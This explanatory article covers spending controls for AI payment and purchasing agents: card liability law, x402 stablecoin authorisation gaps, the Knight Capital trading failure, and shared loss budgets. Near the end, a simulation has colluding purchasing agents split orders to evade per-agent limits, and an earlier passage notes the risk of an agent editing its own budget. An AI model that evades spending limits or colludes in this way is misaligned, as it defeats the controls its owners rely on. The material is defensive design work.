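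Louck and colleagues told Google about the leak of payment details. Google accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to fix it.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

The law also limits how much a cardholder can lose. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act covers credit cards and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers consumers' debit cards. In the European Union, the main rules come from the second Payment Services Directive.

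| Unauthorised payment | Most the cardholder can lose |
|---|---|
| US credit card | $50 |
| US debit card, if the consumer reports its loss or theft within two business days of discovering it | $50 |
| US debit card, if the consumer reports it later | $500 |
| US debit card, if the consumer doesn't report the payment within 60 days of the statement | No fixed limit on further losses after the 60 days |
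| EU, lost, stolen or misappropriated card | Usually €50, but no limit for fraud or gross negligence |

Visa and Mastercard often waive the cardholder's share of the loss. Businesses can have less protection, because US debit rules cover only consumer accounts and EU rules let banks agree on different terms with companies.

These limits apply only if the payment was unauthorised. Suppose an agent wrongly spends $900 on a US credit card. The cardholder loses at most $50 if the law treats the purchase as unauthorised, and the full $900 if it doesn't. The $50 limit should apply if a thief steals and uses the card number, but it is much less clear whether it applies when the cardholder's own agent misunderstands a request or believes a seller's false claim.

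Under US credit card law, a use is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder makes it without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. A bank could argue that the user gave the agent authority by giving it the card. The user could reply that this authority covered only black running shoes for up to $150.

In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the cardholder had authorised the use by voluntarily lending the card, so the $50 cap on liability for unauthorised use didn't protect him. By the same reasoning, a spending limit in an agent's prompt might not protect the agent's owner in a dispute with the card issuer.

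A limit in a signed mandate could be stronger evidence, because the shop and the wallet can read it before accepting the payment. If they approve a $900 purchase under a $150 mandate, the user can show that both ignored the limit. The mandate helps much less if the agent buys the wrong shoes for $140, which is within the limit. The cardholder in the 1978 case lent his card to a person, and it is unsettled whether courts should treat software as someone with authority of its own or as the cardholder's tool.

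US debit rules also generally don't protect consumers against payments made by someone they gave their card or login details to, until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A user who gives an agent those details may therefore have less protection than one whose details were stolen.

In the EU, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank has to show that the payment was properly authenticated, and a record that someone used the card isn't always enough to prove consent. An open mandate would help the bank, since it proves that the user agreed to let the agent buy within certain limits. The user could still argue that they never agreed to a particular purchase. The bank might also argue that giving card details to an agent is grossly negligent, especially if the card's terms forbid it.

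EU consumers can also usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so it may not matter whether they authorised it. Exceptions include personalised goods and hotel bookings for fixed dates. US federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases, so buyers there depend more on the shop's return policy.

Some shops have tried to settle in their terms who is liable for an AI assistant's purchases. Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026) reports that Target, a US retailer, changed its terms in March to treat any order by its Gemini-powered assistant as authorised by the user, even if the assistant made a mistake. According to Futurism's *Damaged Goods*, a spokesperson said that customers could still try to return their purchases. The ordinary return policy is therefore the main protection against a wrong item,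 whatever the size of the order.

### Banks and shops that refuse agents

Some companies avoid these problems by refusing outside agents altogether. In October 2026, Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank was blocking such agents from logging in to or acting on customers' accounts because of security risks (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*).

In November the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan was also blocking purchases by agents whose users had given them a card number. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) adds that agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. The reported block applies to card numbers that customers hand over, so JPMorgan could still accept agents that use Visa or Mastercard tokens.

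If the bank can recognise the agent, a block reduces the possible loss on that card to zero. But the agent may find another way to pay. Stripe, for example, completes agents' purchases with single-use virtual cards. A user with cards from two banks could also give the agent a card from the other bank, so JPMorgan's block protects JPMorgan's accounts more reliably than it protects the user.

Amazon refuses outside shopping agents too. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, and in 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company, over purchases by the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon has security reasons but also a commercial interest, since it promotes its own shopping assistants.

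Walmart has chosen to admit agents and let customers limit them. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles in October, along with a gateway for agents and new terms for their use. Walmart planned to launch the profiles within a month, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Each agent would have its own profile in the customer's account, which would keep its orders separate and let the customer remove it at any time. The customer could require approval for every purchase or set a limit such as $50, $100 or $200.

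The protection depends heavily on whether the limit applies to each order or to the total over a period. Unlike Visa, Walmart knows what is in the basket, so it could also let customers forbid gift cards or allow only items they have bought before. Walmart has less reason than a bank to be strict, because every purchase it refuses is a lost sale.

Walmart compares the arrangement to adding an authorised user to a credit card. The comparison may not reassure customers, because a cardholder normally has to pay for whatever an authorised user buys.

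## Stablecoin payments and the limits a blockchain enforces

Nobody can reverse a transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, whereas a cardholder can dispute a charge after the money has moved. Programs make millions of small payments on blockchains, mostly in stablecoins, which are digital tokens that their issuers aim to keep at a fixed price, usually one dollar. The most common is Circle's USD Coin (USDC). Its token contract, a program on the blockchain, records how much each wallet holds and accepts or rejects each transfer.

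In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a single web request without opening an account. It is named after the web's long-reserved code 402, "Payment Required". According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, the Linux Foundation now looks after the protocol.

### One x402 payment

Suppose an agent needs a weather forecast that costs one cent. In the exchange that Coinbase's *How it works* describes, the agent buys the forecast from a server, and a facilitator checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain.

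1. The agent requests the forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a quote: one cent in USDC, the address to pay and the payment options it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that payment.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signature attached.
5. The server sends the signature to the facilitator, which confirms that it is valid.
6. The server prepares the forecast and asks the facilitator to settle the payment.
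7. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the token contract and pays the network's fee. The contract moves one cent from the agent's wallet to the seller's.
8. The server sends the forecast.

*ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020) defines the message that the wallet signs in step 3. The message names the payer, the payee, the amount, a start time and an end time. It also contains a nonce, a number that the contract accepts only once, so nobody can reuse the signature for a second payment.

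The contract checks all this when the money moves. An authorisation for one cent can move only one cent, whereas a seller paid by card can sometimes collect 15% more than the issuer approved. However, each signature covers a single transfer and doesn't limit how many other transfers the agent signs.

### The authority gap

A user may approve more details than the signature covers. A mandate, such as one in AP2, can specify the order and the facilitator as well as the merchant, the amount and the deadline. The token contract does not receive the mandate and enforces only the signed fields.

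*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines the authority gap as the set of transaction sequences that the mandate doesn't allow but that someone holding the signature could make the blockchain accept. If there are no such sequences, the signature matches the mandate exactly.

The researchers distinguish nine kinds of violation and work out which ones each of 12 payment methods prevents. The table covers four of these methods. Two are allowances, which let another account, the spender, take tokens from a wallet, one up to a fixed amount and the other without limit. The third is the standard x402 payment described above. The fourth is Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol, which sends the money through an extra contract that checks the terms.

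| Violation | Unlimited allowance | Fixed allowance | Standard x402 | Commerce Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the merchant gets the money | Possible | Possible | Prevented | Prevented |
| One transfer exceeds the agreed amount | Possible | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Several transfers together exceed it | Possible | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| The payment happens after the deadline | Possible | Possible | Prevented | Prevented |
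| Someone other than the chosen facilitator submits it | Prevented | Prevented | Possible | Prevented |
| The merchant credits it to another order at the same price | Possible | Possible | Possible | Prevented |
| The payment happens on a different blockchain | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| More payments remain possible after the agreed one | Possible | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
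| The payment goes through after the payer cancels | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

Cancelling works only if the cancellation reaches the blockchain before the payment, so an agent's owner who notices a mistake may be too late with any of these methods.

You et al. tested the methods on local copies of contract code from Base, Coinbase's blockchain. For each method, they generated 300 mandates for amounts up to $1,000 and periods from 30 seconds to a day, and tried one attack of each kind on every mandate. Two combinations of method and attack didn't need testing, which left 106 combinations and 31,800 trials.

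Every trial gave the result that the researchers had derived from the contracts' rules. All 300 results for each combination were identical, so the evidence amounts to 106 checks of how the code behaves. The researchers wrote both the derivation and the attacks, and the failure of one attack doesn't prove that every other attack would fail. The argument that certain methods prevent a violation therefore rests mainly on the derivation.

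### What a stranger can do with the signature

You et al. also sampled 26,653 signed USDC payments that went through on Base between May and November 2026. For 98.7% of them, any holder of the signature could have submitted the payment. Possible holders include the agent's program, the merchant's server, the facilitator and any other service that relays the request.

The risk is limited because the signature fixes the amount and the payee. Anyone who has the signature can submit it, but only the named merchant gets the money, and only once. The payments were also small, with a median of $0.0055, and 99% of those that could be decoded were below a dollar.

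A holder can still submit the payment before the facilitator does. The facilitator's attempt then fails, and the merchant may refuse to provide the service even though it has the money, so the buyer loses the price of one request. A holder might also present one payment for two orders at the same price, and the merchant may deliver twice and lose the price of the second order.

Someone could also hold the signature back and submit it later. When the sampled payments went through, they typically had 296 seconds left before they expired, close to x402's default of five minutes, but 0.6% had more than 30 days left. If an agent gets an error, assumes that its payment failed and signs another while the first is still valid, a $500 purchase could cost $1,000. It is safer for the agent to cancel the first authorisation, or wait for it to expire, before signing a second.

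The researchers looked at 20-second slices of the sample to see how often merchants might confuse two orders. In 40.1% of cases, another payment in the same slice had the same payer, payee and amount and an overlapping validity period. A merchant can tell such payments apart by recording which nonce belongs to which request. But according to research that You and colleagues cite, most x402 merchants check only the payee and the amount.

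These figures measure opportunities for harm. You et al. didn't observe anyone exploiting them, and the sample may not be typical of agents buying things. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, TRM Labs counts 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million, an average of 26 cents each. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base for *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* and found that about 85% stayed within one account or a group of linked accounts.

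Those payments on Base totaled $44.1 million. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service that Ling and colleagues could name, although up to $20.3 million may have been independent trade. Many of the matching payments in the 40.1% figure could come from operators who send automated payments between their own accounts. Real agents that call the same service repeatedly would also produce matches, so it is hard to say how much lower the figure would be for genuine purchases.

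### Paying without getting the service

Even if the payment matches the mandate exactly, the buyer may not receive anything. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) found that some buyers paid for a service they didn't get and some servers provided a service without being paid. They made more than 25,000 payment requests on test networks and also examined four live services.

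Much of the problem is timing. A web server can answer within milliseconds, while a blockchain takes longer to make a payment final, and x402 relies on the facilitator to connect the two. Waiting for the payment to become final slows the service, but a server that doesn't wait may deliver the forecast and then find that the payment has failed. Li and colleagues also recommend that servers record each payment before delivering anything, so that a buyer can't use it again. They reported their findings privately to Coinbase.

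A buyer loses the price of one request each time a request fails, and an agent that keeps retrying can pay that price many times, as in the retry loops behind many runaway token bills. A seller loses what it spent providing the service. If a seller spends $2 on computing for a job and receives nothing, the buyer's spending limit doesn't cap that loss.

### Putting the mandate into the payment

You et al. found that two changes would close the gaps in the standard x402 payment. In the first, the wallet sets the nonce to a hash of the mandate's terms, instead of choosing it at random as x402 programs normally do. The merchant can then calculate the same hash and check that the payment belongs to the right order. In the tests, this change alone cut successful order swaps from 300 out of 300 to zero.

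The other change is to restrict who can submit the payment. The standard by Kim et al. includes a version of the payment that only the payee can submit. A merchant who uses an ordinary wallet and has a facilitator submit payments would need an extra contract to receive the money, check who submitted the payment, and forward the money. MandateLock, a contract of this kind built by You et al., rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their tests.

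MandateLock uses 25% more network computation than a payment that only the payee can submit. The facilitator pays about $0.0009 per payment, compared with $0.0007 for the standard method. On a $0.0055 payment, fees rise from 13% to 16% of the price. The increase is small, but fees that take this much of the price may already be a problem for sellers of very cheap services.

A more serious drawback is that the person approving the payment sees less. In a test with the MetaMask wallet, the approval screen showed the address of the extra contract instead of the merchant's, and didn't show the order. The blockchain would enforce the terms more strictly, but the user would find it harder to notice if they were wrong. You et al. propose that wallets display the mandate and check that it matches the hash. Their method still requires trusting the software that turns the mandate into a signed payment,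 and it doesn't protect against an attacker who misleads the agent before anyone signs.

### Ten tokens in two payments

An allowance lets the spender decide when to take the money and in what amounts. Suppose a user's mandate permits one payment of ten tokens for a data set, and the user grants an allowance of ten. The token standard in the Ethereum Improvement Proposals lets a spender withdraw several times up to the total, so the spender could take five tokens today and five next week.

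In an example from You et al., a mandate allows one payment of ten tokens or none at all, but the spender splits the amount into two payments of five. Neither the individual payments nor their total exceeds ten tokens. But if the spender takes five and stops, the user has paid half the price of a data set that the seller may never deliver. The example shows that respecting all nine limits on the paper's list isn't enough to match a mandate exactly.

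An allowance also lets the spender choose who receives the tokens. A fixed allowance of ten tokens and an x402 payment of ten tokens both cap the loss at ten, but a thief who controls the spender's account can take the allowance, while one who steals the x402 signature can only use it to pay the merchant.

Lowering an allowance can briefly raise the possible loss, because the new allowance replaces the old one without counting what the spender has already taken. If an owner cuts an allowance from ten to five, and the spender withdraws all ten just before the change takes effect, the spender can then withdraw another five, for a total of 15.

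Some tokens let a user grant an allowance by signing a message with an expiry time. This deadline can be misleading because it limits only when someone can activate the allowance. Once the allowance is active, the spender can use it after the deadline, as happened in all 300 trials by You et al.

An unlimited allowance removes the cap, so the spender can take everything in the wallet, including money that arrives later. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (2022) found that 60% of all approval transactions on Ethereum granted unlimited allowances. That figure predates x402, so it reflects the habits of earlier cryptocurrency users more than those of agents' owners.

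Revoke.cash's *402bridge Hack / Rug Pull* describes how users of 402bridge, a payment service built on x402, lost money after giving its contract an allowance to spend their USDC. In October 2025, about 13 hours after the contract went live, someone obtained the administrator's key and used it to drain users' wallets. They took roughly $18,000 in half an hour and about $21,000 in total over the following weeks. The service said the key had leaked from a server, though some people suspected an inside job.

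Revoke.cash advises former users to cancel the allowance even if their wallets are now empty, because the thief could take any USDC they add. If they had paid with standard x402 authorisations, each signature would have allowed only one payment to a fixed recipient, and the thief could not have used the administrator's key to access their wallets.

x402 also has a scheme called "upto", in which the buyer signs a maximum and the facilitator decides how much to charge. This suits services whose cost isn't known in advance, such as text from a language model. Fireblocks' *x402 Agent* warns that it gives the merchant discretion within the maximum, and recommends fixed amounts unless the buyer needs variable pricing. An agent that signs a maximum of $1 for a two-cent answer could pay 50 times what the answer is worth. Ling and colleagues found that hardly anyone uses the scheme.

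### A wallet that can run out

Fireblocks provides wallets and payment controls for companies. By default, its x402 program checks that the wallet holds enough money before signing a payment. Fireblocks stresses that this check isn't a spending limit. If a wallet holds $50 and a server that normally charges one cent quotes $40, the payment passes the check. A $1 cap on each payment would block it.

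Fireblocks enforces spending rules on its own systems when the agent requests a signature. The agent never holds the wallet's key, so the rules still apply if someone takes over the agent's machine. Fireblocks recommends a cap of about $1 per payment, an hourly or daily total, a list of permitted recipients and human approval for large payments. It also recommends requiring two people to approve any change to the rules.

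The cap per payment should be close to the expected price. A $1 cap is about 180 times the median payment in the sample from You et al., so a dishonest server could charge many times its usual price without reaching the cap. An agent that buys only one-cent forecasts could have a cap of two cents.

Signing an x402 payment also doesn't put any money on hold, so an agent with $10 in its wallet could sign fifteen $1 payments before any of them settled. The first ten to settle would empty the wallet, and the other five merchants would get nothing.

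An owner who prefunds a wallet with $10 can't lose more than $10, even if the agent is hijacked, the other rules are wrong or a spender has an unlimited allowance, because the token contract can't move tokens that aren't in the wallet. A card account doesn't always give this protection, since a seller's forced charge can push its balance below zero. But the wallet's owner can't dispute or reverse a payment, so they should be prepared to lose the whole balance.

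Refilling the wallet raises the cap, just as a daily reset does. Fireblocks suggests combining regular top-ups with an hourly or daily limit, but this only slows the loss. To cap the month's loss at $200, a company has to stop refilling the wallet once the starting balance and top-ups total $200. The agent must also be unable to draw on the company's main wallet.

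## Knight Capital and limits checked before a trade

A stockbroker agrees to buy shares first and pays for them later, so faulty software can commit it to far more than it can afford, whereas a prepaid wallet can't lose more than it holds. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a large US broker, made trades that no customer had ordered. The trades cost the firm more than $460 million and nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

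The program wasn't an AI agent, but it failed as one might, by repeating a permitted action tens of thousands of times a minute. Knight had a price cap, position limits and a monitoring screen, but none of them stopped the trades, mainly because they weren't connected to the program that sent the orders.

### One server out of eight

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, set out its findings in the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

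At the time, Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main programs, a router called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop once the customer's order was filled.

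In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders.

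| Result | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customer orders that set off the fault | 212 |
| Trades | Over 4 million |
| Shares traded | Over 397 million |
| Unwanted shares bought | About $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks |
| Unwanted shares sold short | About $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks |
| Final loss | Over $460 million |

That is nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order. Selling short means selling shares the seller doesn't own, so Knight had to buy those shares later at whatever they then cost.

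Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight's technicians had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

### Limits that couldn't stop an order

The first warning came about 90 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the 9:30 open. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

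Knight's price cap kept a customer order's price within 9.5% of the best price on the market. It didn't apply to orders for the day's first auction that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 customer orders were of that kind. It probably wouldn't have helped much anyway, because it checked an order's price and not how many times the router had already filled it.

The unwanted shares went into an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a position limit of $2 million. Knight's final positions were worth about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times that limit. The router kept trading because Knight hadn't linked the account to any control that could block orders. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits too, but these didn't count orders that hadn't been filled yet.

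Senior staff saw the positions grow in PMON, a monitoring program that showed trades only after they had happened and fell behind when trading was heavy. PMON sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so a person had to remember each limit to notice that Knight had exceeded it. Staff also couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from, because the 33 Account held positions from several sources.

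Knight already had a working limit in one of its trading groups, where certain strategies shut down automatically when their losses or profits passed a set amount. But Knight tended to fix only the fault that had just occurred. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data in the live market. It changed that desk's system without considering whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

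The SEC suggested a simple check that Knight lacked, comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This would detect, for example, the router buying 5,000 shares for a customer who wanted 500. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't send this information to the router.

### What the market access rule requires

A rule against this kind of failure already existed. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in 2011. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires any broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that are "reasonably designed" to do the following:

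- reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a total credit or capital threshold set in advance;
- reject orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they seem to be duplicates.

The broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify them.

The rule lets each broker choose its own thresholds but requires an automatic check before each order reaches the market. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, illustrates the reason with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

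The check for mistaken orders catches errors that a dollar limit would miss. In another of the SEC's examples, a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 accidentally orders 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a dollar limit would apply to both equally, but a check against the current market price would reject the second.

The requirement for exclusive control deals with brokers that let customers send orders straight to an exchange, some of which had relied on the customers' own limits. The SEC objected that customers who controlled the limits would be policing themselves. An agent that can edit its own budget poses the same problem. A broker may use another company's software for the checks, but that company must be independent of the customer.

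The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the failure had already cost the firm.

Brokers still make similar mistakes. The *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable thresholds or exempted some types of order from their checks. Others had no adequate process for approving temporary limit increases and reversing them.

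### How a threshold would have capped the position

A threshold on total exposure applies to the combined value of everything the firm has bought or sold short and every order still waiting to trade. Before sending a new order, the program adds that order's value to the total and refuses the order if the new total would exceed the threshold.

With a threshold of $50 million, the faulty program in the SEC's example could place 8,333 orders of $6,000 each, for a total of $49,998,000. The check before each trade would refuse the next order because it would bring the total to $50,004,000. The fault would have lasted just over eight seconds by then, and the position couldn't exceed $50 million however long people took to notice.

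Knight's positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. At that rate, they would have reached a $50 million threshold in about 20 seconds and the 33 Account's $2 million limit in less than one second.

The threshold has to apply to the sum of purchases and short sales. Subtracting one from the other would have put Knight's final exposure at only $350 million. That figure understates the risk because Knight had bought and shorted different stocks, so the ones it bought could fall while the ones it shorted rose.

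Orders waiting to trade have to count too, just as a token budget reserves tokens for a call before making it. The SEC allows brokers to count these orders at less than full value, because some trading strategies involve cancelling most orders. A broker that expects one order in ten to trade could then have $500 million of orders waiting under a $50 million threshold. If a fault makes them all trade, the position will be ten times the threshold. The SEC tells brokers to keep checking such estimates, but past trading doesn't reliably predict what a malfunctioning program will do.

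Several servers enforcing one limit also need a shared total, like sub-agents with a common budget. The SEC accepts a simpler method, which is to divide the limit in advance. A customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges could have $200,000 at each. This is safe but wastes some of the limit, because the broker can't move an unused portion to another exchange.

### The loss that remains

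A threshold on exposure caps the size of the position, but the loss depends on what prices do next.

| Price change | Loss on $50 million of shares bought | Loss on $50 million of shares sold short |
|---|---|---|
| 7% against the firm | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 50% against the firm | $25 million | $25 million |
| Shares become worthless | $50 million | None |
| Shares triple in price | None | $100 million |

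The first row is closest to Knight's case, since Knight lost about 7% of its $6.65 billion position. A smaller position might have lost a smaller percentage, because Knight's own trading moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

The last row shows that a threshold doesn't strictly cap the loss on short sales, because a share price has no upper limit. The position can also grow past the threshold without a new order. If shares sold short for $50 million rise by 20%, the firm has lost $10 million and its exposure is $60 million. The check can block further short sales, but it has to let the firm buy the shares back.

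A low threshold would also block legitimate business. A firm as large as Knight might need far more than $50 million for normal trading, so its overall threshold would have to be high. Tighter limits on individual accounts and programs could catch a fault much earlier.

### AI agents that trade

Some AI trading systems already use this approach. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent that bets on future events and a separate program that checks its every order. The program caps the size of each bet, the total at stake and the amount bet on any one event. It also closes positions that lose too much, which reduces some of the losses that an exposure cap still allows. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) recommends that the part of a system that chooses trades be unable to change the limits.

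Language models can weaken such a system if they help write the limits. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) notes that some prototypes use a model to turn a written policy into rules that software can enforce. The model may translate the same policy differently each time, so someone needs to check the resulting rules.

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested limits on two of Anthropic's Claude models in a simulated market. One limit capped the total size of open orders, so an agent couldn't get past the check on each order by splitting a large one. With all the limits on, Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded about 15% less when its task was to both buy and sell. But the cap on the total blocked only 9 of its 89 refused orders, while a rule against placing orders at too many different prices blocked 63. The cap on the total therefore reduced trading little, at least in these small simulated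 tasks.

Options are harder to limit than shares. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gives the example of a trader who sells a put with a fixed price of $100 per share and buys another at $95 as protection. The trader can lose at most $400, but could lose $9,900 without the second option. A limit of one contract sold would allow either trade, so a useful limit has to be based on the worst possible loss on the whole position.

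Wang and Saxena examined 26 AI systems for trading options, 22 of which could place orders. Ten of the 22 enforced some limit outside the model before a trade, but only four enforced a maximum loss. Thirteen of the 26 could reach positions with no upper limit on the loss.

### Actions without a market price

Knight's exposure was easy to add up because all 154 stocks were priced in dollars. The same method could work for a group of purchasing agents, whose orders also have prices. It is much harder to apply to an agent that sends 40 emails, deletes a folder and changes a customer's address. The owner could count the actions, but deleting a worthless file would then count the same as deleting the company's accounts.

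Knight could also use the market to close its unwanted positions, selling the shares it had bought and buying back those it had sold short, so it lost about 7% of the position rather than all of it. An agent's owner can't take back a leaked document, and can recover a deleted database only if a copy exists. The agent's first action may cause the full loss, while the running total is still close to zero.

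The check the SEC suggested for Knight's router may be more useful for such agents because it doesn't need prices. If a user asks an agent to delete three named files, a separate program can block a fourth deletion or the deletion of any other file. This works only if someone can state the request precisely enough for software to check, which is easy for three named files but difficult for "clean up the old data".

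## A simulated fleet of purchasing agents

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose giving all of a company's agents one shared allowance for losses that nobody can undo. They tested the idea on a simulated fleet of fifty purchasing agents. The allowance kept losses within the company's tolerance when the software priced each order correctly, but often failed to when the software mispriced orders.

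Companies are starting to use agents for purchasing. AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for business software, lets customers give a buying agent a budget and rules for choosing products, according to *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026).

### Fifty agents and one price alert

Each simulated agent buys for one product line and has a rate limit and a $50,000 ceiling per order. The company tolerates at most $250,000 of exposure in a trading day, where exposure is the money it would still lose after refunds, cancellations and any other recovery.

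The simulation divides the day into 1,000 ticks. In an ordinary tick, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order, which gives about 25 orders a day across the fleet. When a supplier's price alert arrives, the chance rises to 5% for 50 ticks, and the fleet proposes about 125 orders in that time. The median order is about $15,000. The company recovers an average of 75% of an order's value, but the share varies from order to order.

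### Reserving the loss that may remain

The proposed remedy is software that every order has to pass through.

1. The software works out the type of action from the tool and the service that the agent is calling. The agent can't choose the label.
2. It looks up a loss that 95% of such actions won't exceed. This is the action's charge.
3. It compares the charge with what remains in the agent's own account, in the account of the workflow the agent belongs to, and in the company's account.
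4. If all three have enough left, it reserves the charge in all of them at once. Otherwise it refuses the action or refers it to a person.
5. When the order goes through, the charge counts against the accounts for the rest of the period. If the agent cancels the order, the software returns the reservation.

In the simulation, the charge for a purchase is 0.52 of the order's value, so a $40,000 order is charged at $20,800. Suppose the agent's account has $30,000 left, the workflow's has $60,000 and the company's has $19,000. The software refuses the order because the charge exceeds the company's balance, even though the agent and its workflow are both within their budgets.

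If the company's account still holds the full $250,000, it can cover twelve of these orders, which together reserve $249,600. The software rejects the thirteenth. The twelve orders are worth $480,000, and at the average loss of 25% they cost the company $120,000.

A simple $250,000 cap on the value of orders would have allowed only six orders. In a test that mixed refundable and final purchases, pricing purchases by type let through 1.8 times as much value as such a cap. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the types of purchase were more alike.

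A token budget reserves the most tokens a model call could use, but here one order in twenty loses more than its charge. The total loss usually stays within the budget because most of the other orders lose much less than their charges. This works only if the losses are largely independent of each other.

### Results with correct prices

Exposure exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 simulation runs with only the individual limits, and in none of the 300 with the shared budget. The true failure rate with the shared budget could still be as high as 1.3%. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then varied the fleet size but kept the tolerance at $250,000.

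| Agents | Average exposure with individual limits | Average exposure with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About $120,000 |
| 50 | $600,000 (2.4 times the tolerance) | About $120,000 |
| 200 | $2.4 million (9.7 times) | About $120,000 |
| 1,000 | $12 million (48 times) | About $120,000 |

The 48 in the last row is simply 20 times the 2.4 for a fleet of fifty, because a fleet of 1,000 is 20 times as large. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents might be able to bear a larger loss, but the table shows that a company can exceed its tolerance by adding agents, without loosening any agent's limits.

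The shared budget also limited order splitting, in which an attacker divides one large payment into many small ones. In the simulated attack, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million in pieces below the $50,000 limit. The individual limits let all of it through, and total exposure rose to 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget let through $459,000 however finely the attacker divided the money, because two half-size orders use as much of the budget as one full-size order.

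Still, the charge for $459,000 of orders is about $239,000, so the attacker used nearly the whole day's budget and left little for honest agents. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the amount to $200,000. But 5% is $12,500, which covers an order of only about $24,000, so no agent could then place a $50,000 order.

The attack results also depend on a generous assumption about how much stolen money the company recovers. The rise from 2.4 to 3.9 times the tolerance is $375,000, exactly a quarter of $1.5 million, which suggests that the company recovers 75%. If it recovered nothing, the $459,000 would be 1.8 times its tolerance.

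*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) shows how splitting a large payout into smaller ones can defeat a similar system for a single agent. A $500 refund requires a reserve of 675 units, so a budget of 500 blocks it. Ten $50 coupons cost the company the same amount, but each is small enough to need no reserve. Chen therefore adds up everything the agent gives one customer over a period and sets the reserve at 1.5 times the total above $50. The software also has to calculate the reserve for all ten coupons before issuing the first. If it did so one coupon at a time, seven would fit within the budget.

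Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested a circuit breaker, which stops the whole fleet once recorded losses reach the tolerance. When losses were reported to the breaker immediately, exposure ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. With a delay of 50 ticks, exposure ended at 2.2 times the tolerance, because the rush of orders also lasts 50 ticks and was over before the breaker tripped. A real company might not know for weeks how much of an order it can recover. A check before each order, like the one the market access rule requires of brokers, avoids this delay.

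### The useful work it refused

The shared budget let through all the routine orders that came before the price alert, but only 14% of the orders the alert caused. Many of the refused orders would have made sense individually. Once the budget ran out, the software also refused routine orders until the next period.

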